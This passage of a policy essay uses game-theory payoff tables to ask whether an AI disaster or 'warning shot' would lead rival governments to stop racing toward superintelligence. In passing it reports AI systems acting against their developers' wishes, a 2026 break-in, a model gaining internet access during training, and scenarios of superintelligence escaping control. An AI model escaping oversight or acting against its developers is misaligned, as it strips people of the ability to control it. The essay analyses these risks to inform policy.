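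An AI-driven cyberattack on power or water supplies would be easier to attribute to AI, because investigators can often recognise the speed at which AI agents work. Whether it alarmed people would depend on how much it disrupted daily life. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the American Southeast, and the White House became involved. The larger difficulty is that experts have predicted such attacks for years, so if they slowly become more frequent, no single one may come as a surprise, and companies can argue that the answer is better AI for defence. If a hostile government had ordered the attack, people would blame that government.

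Military successes are even less promising, because an army that saw AI-controlled drones defeat a much larger force would probably want such drones too. An event is most likely to pass the sixth and seventh tests if a system clearly acts against its developer's wishes. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was such an event, but it killed nobody.

*Will there be warning shots?* also questions whether anyone could learn the right lesson. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its crew of three during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and to see that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI developers to alchemists, who saw colleagues go mad but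 did not know that mercury was poisoning them. They say developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

Their comparison is fair about the inner workings of AI models, but a developer can contain a model better without fully understanding it. OpenAI, for instance, cut its most advanced training off from the live internet after one model had gained access. An unexplained failure might even make it harder for competitors to distance themselves from it, because they can't show that their own systems lack a fault nobody can identify.

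Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments would respond sensibly. Many experts thought that COVID-19 might have leaked from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. If people in several governments already wanted to ban superintelligence, a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban, even if the system involved was far from superintelligent.

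Others think a survivable disaster is more likely. *preparing for a warning shot* argues that early safety researchers expected AI to go from apparently safe to catastrophic very quickly, and that this now looks less likely because capabilities have turned out to be uneven. A system might be capable enough to cause harm but too limited to get away with it. The post also argues that almost nobody is preparing for such an event, especially an ambiguous one. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* suggests that political groups who get their news from different feeds might not recognise the same event as a warning.

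A disaster may also be unnecessary. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had exploded one, and job losses or deliberate campaigns could make AI a political priority without any accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how concern grew in 2023. In March, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By November, 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, but the events are a matter of record. No AI disaster had prompted them, which shows that officials can become worried without one. However, no government stopped its developers from training larger models in response.

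### A race between two governments

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100 and losing 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 50 to each. If both hold back, each gets 60, because it keeps the benefits of existing AI and avoids the cost of a race. If either or both race, a disaster follows with probability p, and a disaster is worth −900 to each side.

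A government that races while its rival holds back can expect 100(1 − p) − 900p, or 100 − 1,000p. If both race, each can expect 50 − 950p. A government that holds back while its rival races can expect −900p, because it has no chance of winning but still suffers any disaster.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Value if p = 1% | Value if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 60 | 60 |
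| Race | Hold back | 90 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 40.5 | −45 |
| Hold back | Race | −9 | −90 |

At 1 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, because 90 is more than 60 and 40.5 is more than −9. Both governments therefore race, and each ends up with less than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At p = 10 percent, joint restraint is now stable, because a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (60) than by racing (0). But racing together is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−45) than by holding back (−90). The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at p = 4 percent, where racing alone is worth 60, the same as joint restraint.

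If a rival is certain to race, fear of the disaster never makes it sensible to hold back. Joining the race improves a government's position by 50(1 − p), and the −900 cancels out because the government faces the same risk either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. A country that waits while its rival races does not make a catastrophe any less likely, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace and the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to strike first.

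This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose one racer brings a 10 percent risk and two bring 20 percent, because each cuts corners to keep up with the other. Joining the race is then worth −140, and holding back is worth −90. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for any risk above about 14.7 percent with two racers. A disaster that people blamed on haste could therefore encourage restraint more than one that showed only that the technology is dangerous. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

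### Is the race a trust dilemma?

The best-known case for treating the race as a trust dilemma is *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument and concludes that a race would be extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it succeeded. If a country lost control of a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces, the system could also destroy that country. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. A government that understood these dangers would race only if it expected its rival to race.

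They give an example in which each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In the two-player example above, it needs to be more than 83 percent sure of its rival's cooperation if p is 5 percent, 43 percent sure if p is 10 percent, and 20 percent sure if p is 20 percent. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and the more both governments fear a race, the less sure each has to be that the other will cooperate.

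Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. If losing were worth −100 instead of 0, racing together would be worth 0 before counting the risk of disaster. With p at 10 percent, a government would now have to be 60 percent sure that its rival would hold back. An event that made each country more afraid of both the technology and its rival could leave them no closer to an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman also recognise that a government may knowingly risk everyone's survival. Suppose Washington thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping its control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Washington will then build one, since that is the smaller risk. They argue that better information about China could change this choice, because a government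 that trusted China to hold back would have no reason to run the 10 percent risk.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses to improve safety while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the model describes how governments behave when they think only about each other. Its measure of security leaves out the damage from a disaster, which a warning shot would bring to a government's attention.

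Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has a better argument for the same conclusion. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so it can wait and retaliate if attacked. If building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, a country that waits has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The post replies that the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with victory. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. The two-player example uses the same ratio, but its threshold is 4 percent because it gives joint restraint a value of 60, while the post gives it zero.

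Ash is still right that a deceived country may have no way to respond. The reply shows only that both governments could prefer an agreement, but they would still have to detect cheating early.

### Leaders, laggards and secret progress

Competitors are seldom exactly level, and the one behind may need a much bigger fright before it pauses. In the model Roussel and colleagues use, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses is less likely to win but would do so safely. They find four possible situations. In the first, each country races whatever the other does, and in the second, each pauses whatever the other does. The third is a trust dilemma. In the fourth, which they call subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

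Their formulas show how wide the gap between the two can be. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both behave alike, the winner takes the whole prize, and uncertainty about the technology is moderate. If a catastrophe would be as bad as victory is good, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. The laggard will join the pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. If an accident cut the leader's chance to 60 percent, the laggard would be easier to persuade, because that threshold would fall to about 1.1. But the leader would be less willing to pause while the laggard raced, because its own threshold for doing so would rise from about 0.3 to 1.5.

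Fudenberg and Koh examine a race in which two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Only racing can last if the risk is low, and only a safe pace can last if it is high. In between, the companies may settle into either. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

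In the middle range of risk, one company can't bring about restraint by setting an example. In one of the paper's illustrations, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. It loses little by slowing down, but achieves nothing unless the rival changes its behaviour too. Faster safety research would help, because a company that kept to a safe pace would then give up less growth. In the same illustration, the middle range begins at a risk of 0.5, but it would begin at 0.1 if safety research advanced at nine-tenths of the fastest possible speed of AI development instead of half.

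Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. The longer the rival takes to find out, the more the company gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models.

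*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between states and shows why the delay matters. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 2, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. With quick detection, the side that cheats first has about an even chance of winning. If a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9, so both sides keep the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.62 at the same risk. The risk of catastrophe would then have to exceed 44 percent for the agreement to hold.

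Experts disagree about how well governments could detect cheating. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that countries can control a technology more easily if its military and civilian uses look different and if it is not used throughout the economy. They conclude in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI is a very poor candidate by this test, and propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to keep military AI recognisably distinct. Katzke and Futerman apply the same test and agree about AI in general, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

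### When only the victim takes fright

In the two-player example, suppose that both governments start with an estimate of 1 percent. A disaster then strikes one of them, and it raises its estimate to 10 percent. The other government blames the victim's carelessness and stays at 1 percent, so it still does better to race whatever the victim does. The victim can see this and expects −45 from racing and −90 from holding back, so it races too, despite its higher estimate.

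The frightened government could pay its rival to hold back, for example through trade concessions. It values joint restraint at 60 and joint racing at −45, so it would give up a great deal to avoid the race. The rival values joint restraint at 60 and racing alone at 90, so a payment of 31 would bring its value for restraint to 91, just above what it would get by racing alone. The frightened government would keep 29, which is more than the 0 it would expect from breaking the deal and racing alone. But the rival could take the payment and race in secret, so the frightened government could not rely on the deal without a way to check that the rival was holding back.

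Even if a catastrophe frightens both governments, each may not know that the other is frightened. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that countries will have reasons to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. The risks are common knowledge when each country knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Two governments that privately put the risk at 10 percent will both race if each thinks that the other probably still puts it at 1 percent. Public statements may not convince either government, because a rival that wanted to win would also have a reason to sound frightened if this might slow the other side.

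Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that all countries see the same benefits and risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work. Neither therefore addresses these differences, which the history of onlookers suggests are the main problem. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation, but governments would still have to notice those risks.

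### What would make one disaster enough

In the two-player example, a single disaster could lead to joint restraint only if both governments then put the risk above 4 percent. Whether the onlooker does so could depend on how it explains the disaster. In the earlier example of an onlooker judging another project's disaster, the onlooker raised its estimate of its own risk only from 2.9 to 3.3 percent when it was fairly sure that the victim had been careless. If it used this estimate as the risk of the race, it would keep racing. If it was certain that the victim had been careful, its estimate rose to about 14 percent, and it would then hold back if it thought its rival was at least 30 percent likely to do the same.

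A small disaster might be enough to bring cooperation if both governments were already close to changing course. If each put the risk at 3 percent beforehand, an event that raised its estimate to 5 percent would make joint restraint stable. But each would still have to be 83 percent sure that the other would hold back, so an agreement would need very good verification. Inspectors, secure hardware and draft terms take years to prepare, so governments would have to begin before the disaster. They would also need the power to make their own companies comply, and enough time before anyone built a system that they could not control.

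How much a country expects to gain by winning the race also affects whether it will cooperate. Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies much of this debate, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even a country with far superior AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could never be sure of destroying every weapon in a first strike, because it could not rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys or hide bombs in the attacker's cities. If governments believed this and valued winning alone at 70 instead of 100, joint restraint would become stable at a risk of about 1 percent instead of 4. Persuading them that there is less to win could therefore encourage cooperation as much as a frightening disaster would. Karl Mueller, another contributor, cautions that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so an imaginary advantage could still keep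 them racing.
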